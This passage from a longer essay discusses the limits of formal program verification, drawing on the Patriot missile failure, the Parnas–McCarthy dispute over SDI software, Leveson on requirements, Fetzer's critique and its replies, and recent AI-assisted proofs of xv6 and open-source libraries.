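These distances imply a target moving at 2,000 meters per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters. At either speed, the battery was searching the wrong area. According to the Army's Patriot office, the system lost its target once the window had shifted by half, which would happen after about 20 hours.

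The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, and to run for only a few hours in one place. Under those conditions the error hardly mattered, because after five hours it would misplace such an aircraft by about 12 meters. In the Gulf, the Army kept its batteries in fixed positions and used them against targets more than twice as fast. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

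This case supports the reply much better than Thule does. Let `R` be the statement that the window contains the target. Anyone trying to prove `R` has to limit the error in the time, but the error grows for as long as the system runs. They can't finish the proof until somebody either corrects the arithmetic or writes down an assumption such as "the battery restarts at least once every 20 hours". Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

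On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. A single multiplication gives the 20-hour limit from that data, but officials never worked out when the system would fail. They assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. They had released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

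There were two assumptions: that the running time would stay short, and that people in the field would know it had to. A proof would have exposed the need for a limit, but writing that limit in a design document in Alabama would not have ensured that operators in Saudi Arabia restarted the computer. Assumptions about the environment can also go out of date, so someone has to keep checking them while the system is in use and recheck them all whenever it moves to a new job.

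Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, identified two faults in the design. The software represented time badly, and it used the wrong time. The software engineer Martyn Thomas had questioned why tracking a missile should depend on how long ago somebody switched the computer on. The software could have measured time from the start of the current radar scan instead. Ladkin concluded that fixing either fault would have been enough to prevent the failure. A better program would have needed no assumption about running time, which suggests that engineers can use the formula in practice by checking `E` for assumptions that a design change would make unnecessary.

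### Ladkin's case against Smith

In his 1996 paper, Ladkin accepted that a correctness proof does not guarantee that a program will do what people intend, and said that almost everyone in software engineering accepted this too. He disagreed with Smith's reason, which was that people always build computer systems on models and have no theory of how models relate to the world. Ladkin argued, more convincingly at some points than at others, that this was false of some systems and that Smith needed it to be true of all of them.

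Smith had written that every act of conceptualization does "a certain amount of violence to its subject matter". Ladkin replied that leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. A scale model of an airplane in a wind tunnel has the wrong size and materials, but a description that omits size and materials contains no error. If he says that his jacket is red, that can be true whether or not he mentions the pockets.

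This is correct, and it shows that a partial description can be true. But the assumptions that fail in practice tend to be claims that a list is complete, such as "every object is a missile, a meteor or an aurora", and an omission makes such a claim false. Someone who overlooks a pocket can be wrong that "the jacket has two pockets" and still be right that "the jacket is red". Proofs about effects in the world usually need at least one claim of completeness. McCarthy's list for the airport ends with one, that there are no airplanes outside the system, and so does the list for the simplified runway.

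Ladkin also pointed to programs whose requirements are purely mathematical, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two small numbers. The program's subject is arithmetic itself, so there is no gap between model and world. Smith's factoring program shows that people can get even a mathematical requirement wrong, but a person can completely check a requirement that short. If Smith meant that no proof could ever show that a program does what people want, this refutes him. The objection is limited, though, because Smith had already allowed that mathematics was a special case. Ladkin himself placed drug dispensers and missile warning, the systems Smith was talking about, among those for which nobody can precisely establish that the system does what people intend.

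Ladkin suggested a way to allow for hardware failure in the specification. If the software provably makes the system satisfy `P` on working hardware, the specification of the whole system can be "either the hardware has failed or `P`". He insisted that this was more than a trick, because if `P` turns out false, everyone knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. He treated human operators in the same way, specifying that the system behaves as described if the operator does what the manual requires. He noted that parts of the flight crew manual for the Airbus A320 already existed in formal notation, but admitted that getting a crew to follow the manual was harder than formalizing it.

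Both devices are environment assumptions in another form, since "either the hardware has failed or `P`" is logically the same as "if the hardware works, `P`". They are sound and useful, but they don't protect anyone from the failure itself. When the faulty chip at NORAD produced false warnings in 1980, bomber crews started their engines even though the specification "either the hardware has failed or the warnings are accurate" was true the whole time.

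Ladkin's most ambitious argument comes from eighteenth-century philosophy. John Locke, on a common reading, held that people perceive only ideas in their own minds, which outside objects cause. Bishop Berkeley objected that nobody could then tell whether an idea resembled its object, because comparing the two requires access to both. Ladkin made the same objection to Smith. If people have access to the world only through models, they can't compare any model with the world, so they can't tell a good model from a bad one. But they plainly can, at least sometimes. They must therefore have some direct access to the world, so in some cases they can describe the world directly in the specification, without a model.

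This seems right as an argument against the view that we can't check our models against the world, but it is less clear that Smith held that view. His evidence includes people who noticed that a model had failed, such as the officers at Thule. His argument requires only that a model can be wrong in a way that nobody has noticed yet.

Berkeley's point is also of limited help with assumptions. Someone with direct access to a coffee cup can check a claim about that cup. But the assumption about radar echoes covers every echo the system will ever receive, and most of those are in the future. People can observe individual echoes, but they have to infer the general claim, and that inference can be wrong even if every observation is accurate.

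A proof can allow for broken chips by including the clause "or the hardware has failed". Ladkin found no equivalent logical device for mistaken requirements. He called requirements "the logical weak point", and he and Smith agree on this.

### Requirements as the weak point

Leaving an assumption out of `E` has a very different effect from leaving a requirement out of `R`. If the proof needs the missing assumption, it has a gap, which a proof checker will find unless the assumption is hidden in the vocabulary. A missing requirement creates no gap. For example, a manufacturer could prove, from excellent assumptions about kitchens, that a refrigerator meets Smith's contract, and the proof would be just as valid if the refrigerator also threw projectiles.

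A proof also cannot establish `E` itself, except from other assumptions. A team might derive the claim about radar echoes from a catalogue of everything in the sky large enough to return one, but it would then be assuming that the catalogue is complete. At some point people have to observe the world directly or ask someone who knows the subject. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, found that checking requirements depends heavily on that kind of expertise. A team in a hurry can also assume too much by accident, and if its assumptions contradict each other, every requirement follows from them.

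Nancy Leveson, a safety specialist, wrote in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020 that she had seen hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, and that none involved a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Leveson (2019), *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gives the example of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced brief spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The programmers had been told that a signal from the legs meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the assumption in `E` that the legs give this signal only on the ground was false.

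Tony Hoare, whose notation started much of the work on program proofs, came to a similar view. A later column in Communications of the ACM quotes him telling a workshop in 1996 that failures had nearly always come from inadequate requirements analysis or inadequate management. He said the world "just does not suffer significantly" from the kind of problem his research had set out to solve.

Leveson's claim needs some care, mainly because of the word "complete": almost any accident can count as a failure of requirements if a complete list would have ruled it out. A programmer would call the Dhahran failure a rounding error, but someone on Leveson's side could call it a missing requirement about running time. Ladkin observed that GAO never said whether the Patriot's requirements included one. There is also a selection effect. Developers of critical software test it extensively against its requirements,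 so the mistakes that survive to cause an accident will mostly be ones that such testing can't find. Her record is strong evidence about where the remaining danger lies, but weaker evidence that proofs have nothing to contribute. A proof of `R` is partly a search for missing assumptions, and the Mars Polar Lander was lost because of missing assumptions.

The later column raises a more awkward problem with this reply, arguing that formal languages can make requirements harder to check because the experts who might spot a mistake often can't read them. The assumption about radar echoes would have been useful in 1960 only if it had reached somebody likely to think of the moon. That person would probably have been an astronomer, who might well have given up on reading the formal logic.

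## Whether missile defense software could be proved correct: Parnas against McCarthy

Even if a team had written down every assumption about missiles, decoys and sensors, it would still have had to prove the software correct. In his essay on verification, Parnas gave five reasons why he found it inconceivable that anyone could do this convincingly for even a small part of the missile defense software. McCarthy thought the critics had no basis in computer science for the authority they claimed.

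### Parnas's five objections

Parnas first noted that the proofs he had seen were for programs of under 500 lines. These programs were also easy to describe. They performed tidy mathematical tasks and avoided side effects, which are changes that one part of a program makes to data used elsewhere. Practical programs depend on side effects. As an example of a harder case, Parnas gave programs that model the earth's gravity field, for which he had never seen a proof. Such programs are longer, have messier specifications, and are often written in languages that are difficult to define formally.

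He then argued that size did not matter as long as there was no specification to prove the software against. Nobody could know the characteristics of Soviet missiles and decoys before the battle, and the enemy could change some of them on the day of the attack. People could still write a specification, but they could not prove that a program satisfying it would do what they expected.

Parnas also distrusted long proofs. Mathematicians have published many proofs with errors. He thought proofs tend to be reliable when they are small, well polished and carefully read. Nobody but the author would read a proof about missile defense software.

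His fourth objection concerned programs that run at the same time and share memory. Suppose two processors share a counter of detected missiles, and each executes `count := count + 1` when its radar finds one. Each processor does this in three steps: it reads the counter, adds one, and writes the result back. If the counter is at 7 and both processors read it before either writes, both write 8, and the count is one too low. The triple `{count = 7} count := count + 1 {count = 8}` is true of a processor working alone, but it fails here because the other processor can change the counter between steps. A proof has to allow for every order in which the steps can mix, and the steps of two ten-step programs can mix in 184,756 ways. Parnas said the most practical methods covered only programs that do one thing at a time. Methods for shared memory existed but were harder to use.

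The software would have to keep working while an enemy destroyed parts of the system. In twenty years Parnas had seen one attempt to prove that a program would get the right answer despite a hardware failure, and he called its assumptions "extremely unrealistic". He knew of no technique for proving a program correct in the presence of unknown failures and errors in the input. In another essay he listed the conditions under which he had seen software cope well with failures, none of which a missile defense met. In those cases, engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

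Most of this describes the state of the art in 1985. Better tools could in principle handle longer programs, check the proofs and deal with shared memory. Smith's argument would be as strong as before, because a proof of any length still relates a program to a model. Only Parnas's objection about specifications resembles Smith's argument, and even there the two men differ. Parnas had led a project to rebuild a Navy program, and his team had shown that people can write complete and precise requirements for military software. But he thought this was easy only for people who had built a similar system before. Without that experience, he thought, we often can't make the necessary decisions "until we can play with the system". So for Parnas, a trustworthy specification comes from experience, which the designers of missile defense did not have and could not safely get. Smith would have agreed that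 experience helps, but he thought even experienced designers work from a partial model.

Parnas ended the essay with the problem of specification rather than size: "I do not know what such a proof would mean if I had it."

### McCarthy's drafts

McCarthy's computer files from July and August 1985 contain three draft replies to the critics: rough notes titled *Computing for SDI* (1985), a letter with the recipient's name left blank, and a short public statement. He later told the RISKS Forum, a mailing list on the dangers of computer systems, that he had made his main point in letters to three Congressmen, so he probably sent some version of the letter.

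McCarthy's main point was that no principle of computer science limits how large a reliable program can be. This is correct, since nobody has found such a principle, and the press reports he had been reading gave him reason to insist on it. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported in the New York Times that Parnas thought it would never be possible to program the battle management computers reliably. The draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) quotes a report in Science that attributed to Parnas a belief in "inherent limitations in software reliability".

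In the 28 August issue of the RISKS Forum mailing list, *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), McCarthy repeated his point and admitted that he did not know the software engineering literature. Parnas replied that McCarthy was criticizing something he had not read. He said the claim was that people could not know with confidence that the program met its specification, or that the specification was the right one. He said nobody had claimed that the program could not be written and debugged.

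The distinction is a good one, though Parnas slightly understated what he had claimed in his own essays. He had introduced one as explaining which properties of the software made it "unattainable", and in another he wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted.

Parnas compared software with older kinds of engineering to explain why he thought we couldn't know whether it would work. If a beam bends a little under one ton and a little more under two, an engineer can be fairly sure what it will do under one and a half, because a small change in the load makes only a small change in the bending. A program, however, can work for 4,095 targets and for 4,097 but crash at 4,096. Testing a few cases therefore reveals little about the cases between them, and a large program has far too many cases to test.

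A correctness proof solves this problem because it covers all the points. McCarthy therefore had a possible answer to half of Parnas's claim. If somebody could construct the proof and a computer could check it, people would have good reason to believe that the program met its specification. He had no comparable answer to the other half, which was about whether the specification was right.

McCarthy said that nobody had a specification yet. The physicists had not settled how the system would detect missiles or destroy them, so the requirements were "completely undetermined", and the estimate of 10 million instructions was no better or worse than any other. He was right to distrust the number. Reginald Adams reported in his 1990 master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, that some analysts had since raised it to more than 40 million.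 But ignorance of the requirements supports optimism no more than pessimism, and Parnas's objection never depended on the number. His objection would also have remained after the physicists settled the design, because the Soviet Union would still decide what its decoys looked like.

The notes of 28 July contain the beginning of a reply to this. McCarthy wrote that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about the enemy's weapons, and that mathematical verification would be especially important for that reason. He didn't elaborate, but there is a sensible argument for this view. A test uses one decoy with one weight and one speed, while a proof can cover every decoy whose weight and speed lie between stated limits, including decoys nobody has built. McCarthy also saw that verifiers would need the simulated battle written as a program that interacts with the defense software, so that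 they could reason about both together. This is close to the method he later described for the control tower. Such a proof helps as long as the enemy stays within the stated limits, but a competent enemy would try to find out what they were.

### The telephone network

McCarthy's best evidence was a program that already existed. In the draft letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) pointed out that AT&T's software for electronic telephone switching had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections between nodes, against an estimated 4,500 interconnections for missile defense. It had worked well from the moment AT&T put it into operation, he wrote, though nobody had ever tested it "in battle". (In the notes, dated three days earlier, the same software is only about as long as the 10 million instructions planned for missile defense. He did not explain the change.)

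Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, used the same comparison before a Senate subcommittee that December. He argued that large systems can compensate for errors, and that the telephone network as a whole is more reliable than its parts (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Parnas answered that the network had been used extensively and did not have to work against an enemy trying to make it fail.

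The comparison refutes the view that a program this large can never work unless somebody first tests all of it at once, but it is much weaker evidence about missile defense. AT&T had been installing electronic switches since 1965, so its engineers had years of ordinary calls to find mistakes in, and a mistake usually just made a call fail.

The enemy matters even more, because an attacker looks for ways to make many parts of a network fail together. A telephone network is more reliable than its switches because calls can go round a failed switch through others, but this works only if the others have not failed for the same reason. In the RISKS Forum, Martin Moore, a software analyst who had written much of the software for destroying stray missiles at Cape Canaveral, imagined a hundred defensive platforms facing a new Soviet trick for escaping detection. He calculated that if a trick that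 fooled one platform had a 90 percent chance of fooling each of the others, the chance that at least ten of the hundred would respond correctly was only about 54 percent. Even without an attacker, the telephone network was vulnerable to shared faults. In January 1990 a mistake in the recovery software of AT&T's long-distance switches spread trouble from one switch to the next and disrupted service for about nine hours.

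McCarthy could have made a closer comparison with Safeguard, a missile defense system the United States built in the 1970s, whose computers controlled radars and interceptors. *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System*, an overview by its developers, describes millions of lines of code and extensive use of simulation. Safeguard is good evidence that people can write missile defense software. But it never faced a missile attack, so nobody found out whether the software would have worked in one, which is the kind of ignorance Parnas was talking about.

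### How reliable a deterrent has to be

McCarthy also remarks in his notes that a defense does not have to be perfect to deter an attack. A Soviet planner who thinks the defense might work may decide not to attack. On this view, the United States could benefit from missile defense software even if nobody fully trusted it.

Whether this answers Parnas depends on what the defense was for. He took Reagan's stated aim literally, and that aim required extremely high confidence that the software would work. A defense that stopped 90 percent of the Fletcher team's 30,000 warheads would ruin many Soviet plans but still let 3,000 through. According to Adams, Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel that Parnas had left, would have counted any progress toward a defense as a major accomplishment. By 1990 the official plan had moved in the same direction. Adams writes that its first phase was meant to reduce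 Soviet planners' confidence, and that it put off dominance over the missile threat until the third phase.

McCarthy's point is sound for the more modest goal of deterrence, but verification matters less for that goal, because a system that deters well enough despite being unreliable does not need to be proved reliable.

The panel seems to have accepted much of Parnas's argument. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with its members in August 1985, reported in the RISKS Forum that they agreed the software described in the Fletcher report could not be built with existing techniques, and that verification, artificial intelligence and automatic programming, even combined, would not change this. They hoped instead to make the problem easier by designing the weapons around the software and by treating reliability as something they could trade away. One suggestion was that the system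 didn't have to work, as long as it was a credible deterrent.

### What later proofs have changed

In 1993 a team at the Aerospace Corporation tried to verify real missile defense software: about 900 lines of code from the Midcourse Space Experiment, a spacecraft for tracking objects as they coast through space. The code assembled commands from the ground into longer messages. *Using SDVS to Assess the Correctness of Ada Software* (Menas, Bouler and colleagues, 1994) reports that the team found two errors while studying the code. After the developers corrected them, the team proved that a modified version handled 57 of 61 types of message correctly.

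They ran into nearly every problem on Parnas's list. Their tool could not handle concurrent tasks, so they rewrote the tasks as procedures that ran in a fixed order. They assumed that the input was never corrupted, and replaced the routine that checks commands for transmission errors with one that always reported success. The proofs for the last four message types needed more memory than was available. The documents they worked from did not specify precisely what the software should do in unusual situations, such as when a command is lost.

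Verified programs have become much larger since then. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. The first one whose code anyone directly verified was Kit, in the late 1980s. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives its size as about 300 lines of machine language. In 2009 researchers completed a proof for a kernel called seL4. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the programming language C and was 200,000 lines long. Some verified systems in everyday use are far bigger. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, a survey by Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023, updated January 2026), lists 250,000 lines for a British air traffic control system and 350,000 for software on a Lockheed military transport plane. But the survey counts a system as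 verified if somebody has proved properties set out in its requirements, and those properties vary a great deal. Proving that a program never divides by zero is much easier than proving that it does everything its users need.

AI has recently made proofs much cheaper. With the help of AI agents, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified all of xv6, a small teaching version of the Unix operating system, in 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, for a kernel of 6,657. At that ratio, 10 million lines of missile defense software would need some 2.4 billion lines of proof, but AI is already writing proofs on a large scale. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries,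 and the journalist Tom Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, put their total length at 180 million lines. Many separate libraries are easier to verify than one program whose parts all affect each other, so nobody has yet shown that a proof of missile defense software is feasible. Still, size now looks like a matter of cost, and Parnas's claim that verification works only for short programs with neat mathematical tasks is out of date.

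Progress has also largely removed his objection about shared memory. The xv6 proof covers eight processor cores that share memory and can interrupt one another at any moment, and it allows for a core that reads an old value because a newer one has not reached it yet. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that the system never produces a wrong output, but not that it ever produces an output. That gap would matter a great deal in a missile defense, because a defense that never fired could satisfy the same kind of theorem.

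Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not inspect their proofs, because a proof checker had verified every step. This answers Parnas's worry about mistakes in the reasoning, provided that people can trust the checker and understand the theorem.

Parnas's objection about specifications stands. The people who verified xv6 had an advantage, since programmers have used systems like Unix for half a century and know what they want from one. A specification for missile defense software depends on what an enemy's decoys will look like, and AI agents do not learn that by writing proofs faster.

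Later proofs have partly answered the objection about damage and bad input. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) lists FSCQ, a file system proved to survive crashes, among earlier successes. The xv6 proof covers a power failure at any moment and shows that the kernel stays safe when a user runs an arbitrary program inside a restricted environment. In each case people could describe the trouble in advance. A proof covers only the failures described in it, so what Parnas called "unknown hardware failures" remain out of reach unless a description happens to be broad enough to include them. In the computer model used for xv6, a power failure stops every core at once, and the memory starts afresh at the next boot. A nuclear explosion in space could instead leave some of the processors running and change the contents of their memory.

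## Whether a proof can say anything about a physical machine: Fetzer and his critics

The proof of xv6 is about a mathematical description of a computer, but the processors that run xv6 are made of silicon. Every correctness proof has a gap like this. James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that this gap makes program verification impossible in principle. His article appeared in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large professional society for computing, and outraged many readers. The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a reading list on the debate, lists fourteen letters to the magazine over the following year, one of them signed by ten people.

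### Fetzer's argument

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked program verification, arguing that almost nobody reads proofs about programs. Fetzer accepted their conclusion but not their reason. He argued that even a flawless proof that everybody had read could not establish with certainty what a program will do when it runs.

Fetzer started from the difference between an algorithm and a program. An algorithm is a method of calculating, such as multiplying by repeated addition. He called algorithms logical structures and had no objection to proofs about them. A program, in his sense, is something a physical machine can execute. He called it a causal model of the algorithm because it makes things happen in the computer that runs it. He thought that people who talk about program verification prove a theorem about the algorithm and then speak as if they had proved it about the program.

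The multiplication program shows what he meant. Its proof relies on Hoare's rule for assignment, which implies that after `p := p + m` the value of `p` is larger by `m`. On an abstract machine this can't fail, because it is what the command means. On a real machine the command is a pattern of electric charge that makes transistors switch, and the stored value grows by `m` only if the transistors work. If one of them fails during the second pass with `m` = 7 and `n` = 3, the machine might finish with 20 instead of 21. The theorem would still hold for the abstract machine but would no longer describe this one.

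The same thing happens outside computing. One plus one is two, but a liter of water mixed with a liter of alcohol makes only about 1.93 liters, because the molecules pack together more closely. The error is in assuming that these volumes add, not in the arithmetic, and chemists discovered it by measuring.

Three verification researchers, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, summarized Fetzer's case in a letter to the magazine. (This Smith is not Brian Cantwell Smith.) The Stanford logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, repeats their summary, which goes roughly like this:

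1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee by mathematics how a program will perform.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for an algorithm, which no machine can execute, but not for a program that a machine can execute.
3. People therefore have little to gain and much to lose from trying to guarantee the reliability of programs.

Fetzer called the summary perfectly reasonable, provided that step 1 represented what supporters of verification believed. The argument depends on step 2. He defended that step by distinguishing "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from "relative" verification, which applies to physical things but is never conclusive because it depends on what people have learned from experience.

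Step 3 is true only in a narrow sense. If no guarantee is possible, an effort to get one will fail, but it may still produce something useful, just as seat belts are useful even though they don't guarantee that anyone survives a crash. Fetzer's abstract is also more careful than his reputation suggests. In it he denies that verification can succeed as a "generally applicable and completely reliable method" for guaranteeing performance, and few people would now disagree. The claim would be far more radical without the words "completely reliable", and many readers thought he was making that more radical claim.

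### How this differs from Smith's argument

In Smith's diagram of computer, model and world, Fetzer's gap is inside the computer. It separates the text of a program from the machine that executes it, and it would exist even for a program that only multiplied two numbers. Smith was concerned with the gap between the model and the world in which the computer acts.

Two Cold War false alarms show how the arguments differ. A faulty chip at NORAD caused the alarm of June 1980, which better hardware would have prevented but perfect software would not. The rising moon caused the alarm at Thule in 1960, and even perfect electronics would not have prevented it, because the system was not designed to account for the moon.

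People are also much better at closing Fetzer's gap. Engineers describe a chip first, and a factory then makes chips to match the description and discards the ones that don't. An enemy's decoys come before the model of them, and the modeler can't discard the ones that don't match. If a computer never departed from its description, Smith's objection would still stand. Fetzer's would be harmless in practice, though he could still say that nobody had proved the computer would keep matching its description.

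### Whether anyone had promised certainty

The letter with ten signatures, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), appeared in March 1989. It called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the magazine's editors for printing it. The signatories mainly objected that Fetzer had attacked a straw man. They said he had cited no published claim that verification gives an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware, and that many technical papers stated the limits carefully. They also said he knew little about the field, citing, for instance, his statement that programs in assembly language, which is close to a machine's own instructions, do not lend themselves to verification. They added that his argument, if it worked, would count equally against most of theoretical computer science.

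One of the ten signatories was Nancy Leveson, whose view of formal verification was close to Smith's idea of relative consistency. The signatories plainly did not think that a proof establishes what a machine will do.

Fetzer's reply, in the same issue, was no more polite. He called the signatories "The Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots. To the charge that he had attacked a straw man, he replied that the position was Tony Hoare's. He admitted that his sentence about assembly language might be "literally false", but said he had been thinking of cruise missiles whose programs rewrite themselves in flight, and invited the signatories to go along and verify them on the way. (The example suits his argument poorly. Self-modifying programs are hard to reason about even on an abstract machine, and his argument was supposed to apply to even the simplest program.) He denied having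 said that verification is useless. He said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the belief that it can guarantee performance, because it cannot.

The editor in chief, Peter Denning, defended the decision to publish. Four computer scientists had reviewed the article, and Fetzer had revised it through four rounds. But Denning noted that the article had gone to the editor for social aspects of computing and could have gone to the editor for dependable computing instead.

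Verifiers clearly understood before Fetzer did his work that a proof could not make a physical machine's behavior certain. The best evidence comes from a 1990 quarrel on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, under the heading *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position*. Charlie Martin, a computer scientist at Duke University, quoted two textbooks. One, from 1982, explains that there is no "bottom line" at which anybody can show that executing a program will have the desired effect, because the hardware is a physical process. In the other, from 1985, Donald Good, one of the ten signatories, lists ways a proved program can still go wrong, including a hardware malfunction, and concludes that "the formal, mathematical approach offers no absolutes".

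But Martin also reported that Hoare had said in print that a program needs no tests once somebody has proved it, an opinion Martin called folly. So Fetzer had at least one real opponent, and Hoare was the most eminent he could have had. In *Fetzer*, a 2019 message to a mailing list on system safety, Peter Ladkin recalled a similar case, in which a teacher had suggested that programs don't need testing if people develop them by methods meant to make them correct from the start.

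### Hoare's missing words

Much of the case against Hoare rested on one sentence, the opening claim of his 1969 paper that programming is an exact science. Fetzer quoted it, and Barwise copied the quotation from him. In their versions, Hoare says that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by deduction. In February 1990 the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out, in a letter that Barwise published in his column, that Hoare had written "all the consequences of executing it in any given environment". Fetzer and Barwise had both left out the last four words without marking the omission. Barwise admitted the mistake. Fetzer told him that earlier drafts of the article had contained an ellipsis, which had somehow disappeared.

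Dudley made a similar complaint about Fetzer's quotation of a 1986 passage in which Hoare declares that computers are mathematical machines and programs are mathematical expressions. Hoare was describing what programming ought to become. In the next paragraph, he calls these statements philosophical and moral principles and admits that "all the actual evidence is against them".

The missing words matter, though perhaps less than Dudley thought. They turn Hoare's sentence into the conditional claim that certain consequences follow given a particular compiler and hardware, which is much easier to defend. But Barwise replied that "environment" has two meanings. In computer science it often refers to an abstract mathematical object, in which case the sentence is true and doesn't describe a physical machine. If it means the physical machine, Fetzer's objection applies again, since reasoning about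 the program's text cannot reveal a cracked solder joint. Barwise wasn't sure that Hoare had separated the two meanings.

The rest of Hoare's 1969 paper gives some reason to think he understood that a proof cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave. Nineteen years before Fetzer's article, he wrote there that confidence in a program's results is limited by the reliability of the electronics. He seems to have been less careful about this when he was trying to inspire people.

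### How wide the gap is at a logic gate

Barwise also quotes the rest of the letter from Bevier, Smith and Young, who looked for the gap at the lowest level of a computer's design. An AND gate is a circuit with two input wires and one output wire, and the output should carry a high voltage only when both inputs do. Its mathematical counterpart is a function that gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. They conceded that physical gates don't always behave like this function, but thought the difference small enough to make Fetzer's objections inconsequential. Denying that the function has anything to do with the gate, they argued, would mean denying that mathematical models of reality can be useful, and therefore that physics is possible.

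The chance of a gate making an error has to be extremely small, because computers use so many gates so often. Suppose a chip has a million gates, each switching a billion times a second, and a gate goes wrong only once in 100 billion billion switchings. The chip would still make a mistake about every 28 hours. Engineers deal with this by using better gates and circuits that detect and correct errors, and they know how well these work because they measure them.

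That last point is the one Fetzer cared about, and Bevier, Smith and Young did not contest it. They described verification as a physical science that aims to make highly accurate predictions about programs running on computers. On this description, verification never offered certainty, and step 1 of Fetzer's argument is false.

Another strength of their reply is that proofs can cover more than the program. If a researcher also verifies the compiler and the processor's design, the only thing below the program left to trust is a description of the gates. The verification pioneer J Moore put it this way in 1989, in a sentence Fetzer enjoyed quoting: "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Fetzer thought it conceded very little. In the Usenet exchange, Martin agreed with Moore but thought the statement was a tautology, no more startling than saying that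 an engine will perform as predicted if its components behave as modeled.

Both of them understated its value. Moore's sentence is false of most computers, because most contain design mistakes. A processor with a mistake in its division circuit can give wrong answers even though every gate behaves exactly as modeled. Making the sentence true of a particular system takes a great deal of work. Once it is true, anyone who wants to know whether the system can be trusted to meet its specification no longer has to ask about the design, only about the gates, which manufacturers understand very well.

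### Verification as applied mathematics

The magazine's editor asked John Dobson and Brian Randell, computer scientists at Newcastle, to put the quarrel in perspective. According to Barwise, they blamed both sides. In their view, verifiers had oversold their work, and its public image no longer matched what verifiers said among themselves. Fetzer had confused the reasons something is true with the usually weaker reasons people have for believing it. A program runs correctly because of what happens in the circuits, and Dobson and Randell did not think anybody should treat a proof as one of the causes. A proof provides evidence by showing that certain kinds of error are impossible, though "this program will execute correctly" remains a hypothesis that people can refute but never prove.

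This is a fair account of what a proof contributes, and it also makes Fetzer's contrast between certain algorithms and uncertain machines look less sharp. People know that a proof about an algorithm is valid because a brain or a proof checker has checked it, and both are physical. *On the Mutual Dependence Between Formal Methods and Empirical Testing* (2020), a philosophical review article, argues that formal proofs of correctness rely on physical computation and that testing relies on formal relations between a program and its specification. An engineer who runs the multiplication program and gets 21 can't tell whether that is correct until she compares it with the specification.

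Barwise asked more generally how applied mathematics is possible. People sometimes use mathematics by stating axioms about the world and deducing what follows, as surveyors do with geometry. More often they build a model out of numbers, functions or sets, prove theorems about the model, and apply the results to the world. In both cases the conclusion about the world depends on an assumption, either that the axioms are true or that the model fits, and there is usually no way to prove that assumption mathematically. People still navigate by such theorems, and are right to. Barwise argued that program verification is no different from other applied mathematics in this respect, and that anyone who wants to single it out must find something peculiar about computers.

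Barwise thought a common mistake had misled both sides. He called it the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. Mathematicians make this mistake all the time while they work, and it does no harm as long as they remember afterward that they were dealing with a model. Barwise found the verification literature unclear about whether its theorems concerned computers or models of computers. When Fetzer forced the verifiers to choose, they chose computers and gave up the claim to be doing mathematics. Barwise thought they had given it up too quickly, since they had been proving theorems about models all along and had good reason to think the models fit the computers.

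Fetzer escaped this charge where computers were concerned, but Barwise convicted him of the same fallacy about proof. Fetzer had defined a proof as a sequence of formulas in which each is either given or follows by a fixed rule. That is a logician's model of proof, and mathematicians had been proving things for two thousand years before anyone invented it. Barwise's example was an argument that establishes one case and says that the others follow by symmetry, which no formal system he knew could express as a general rule. (Proof assistants now have commands for this kind of step, so the example has aged, though the distinction has not.)

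Fetzer suggested that computers are peculiar because programs are causes. Barwise answered that the word "program" covers both an abstract text and its physical copies in particular machines. Proofs are about the text, but it is the copies that act as causes. People understand how the copies produce their effects better than they understand most causes in nature, because people designed the machinery.

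Parnas's comparison of programs with steel beams offers a better candidate. Barwise remarked that if axioms are nearly true and the world is "continuous enough", the conclusions will be nearly true too, but computers lack that continuity. Flipping a single bit of a 32-bit number can change it by more than two billion, so a nearly correct model of a computer may be useless.

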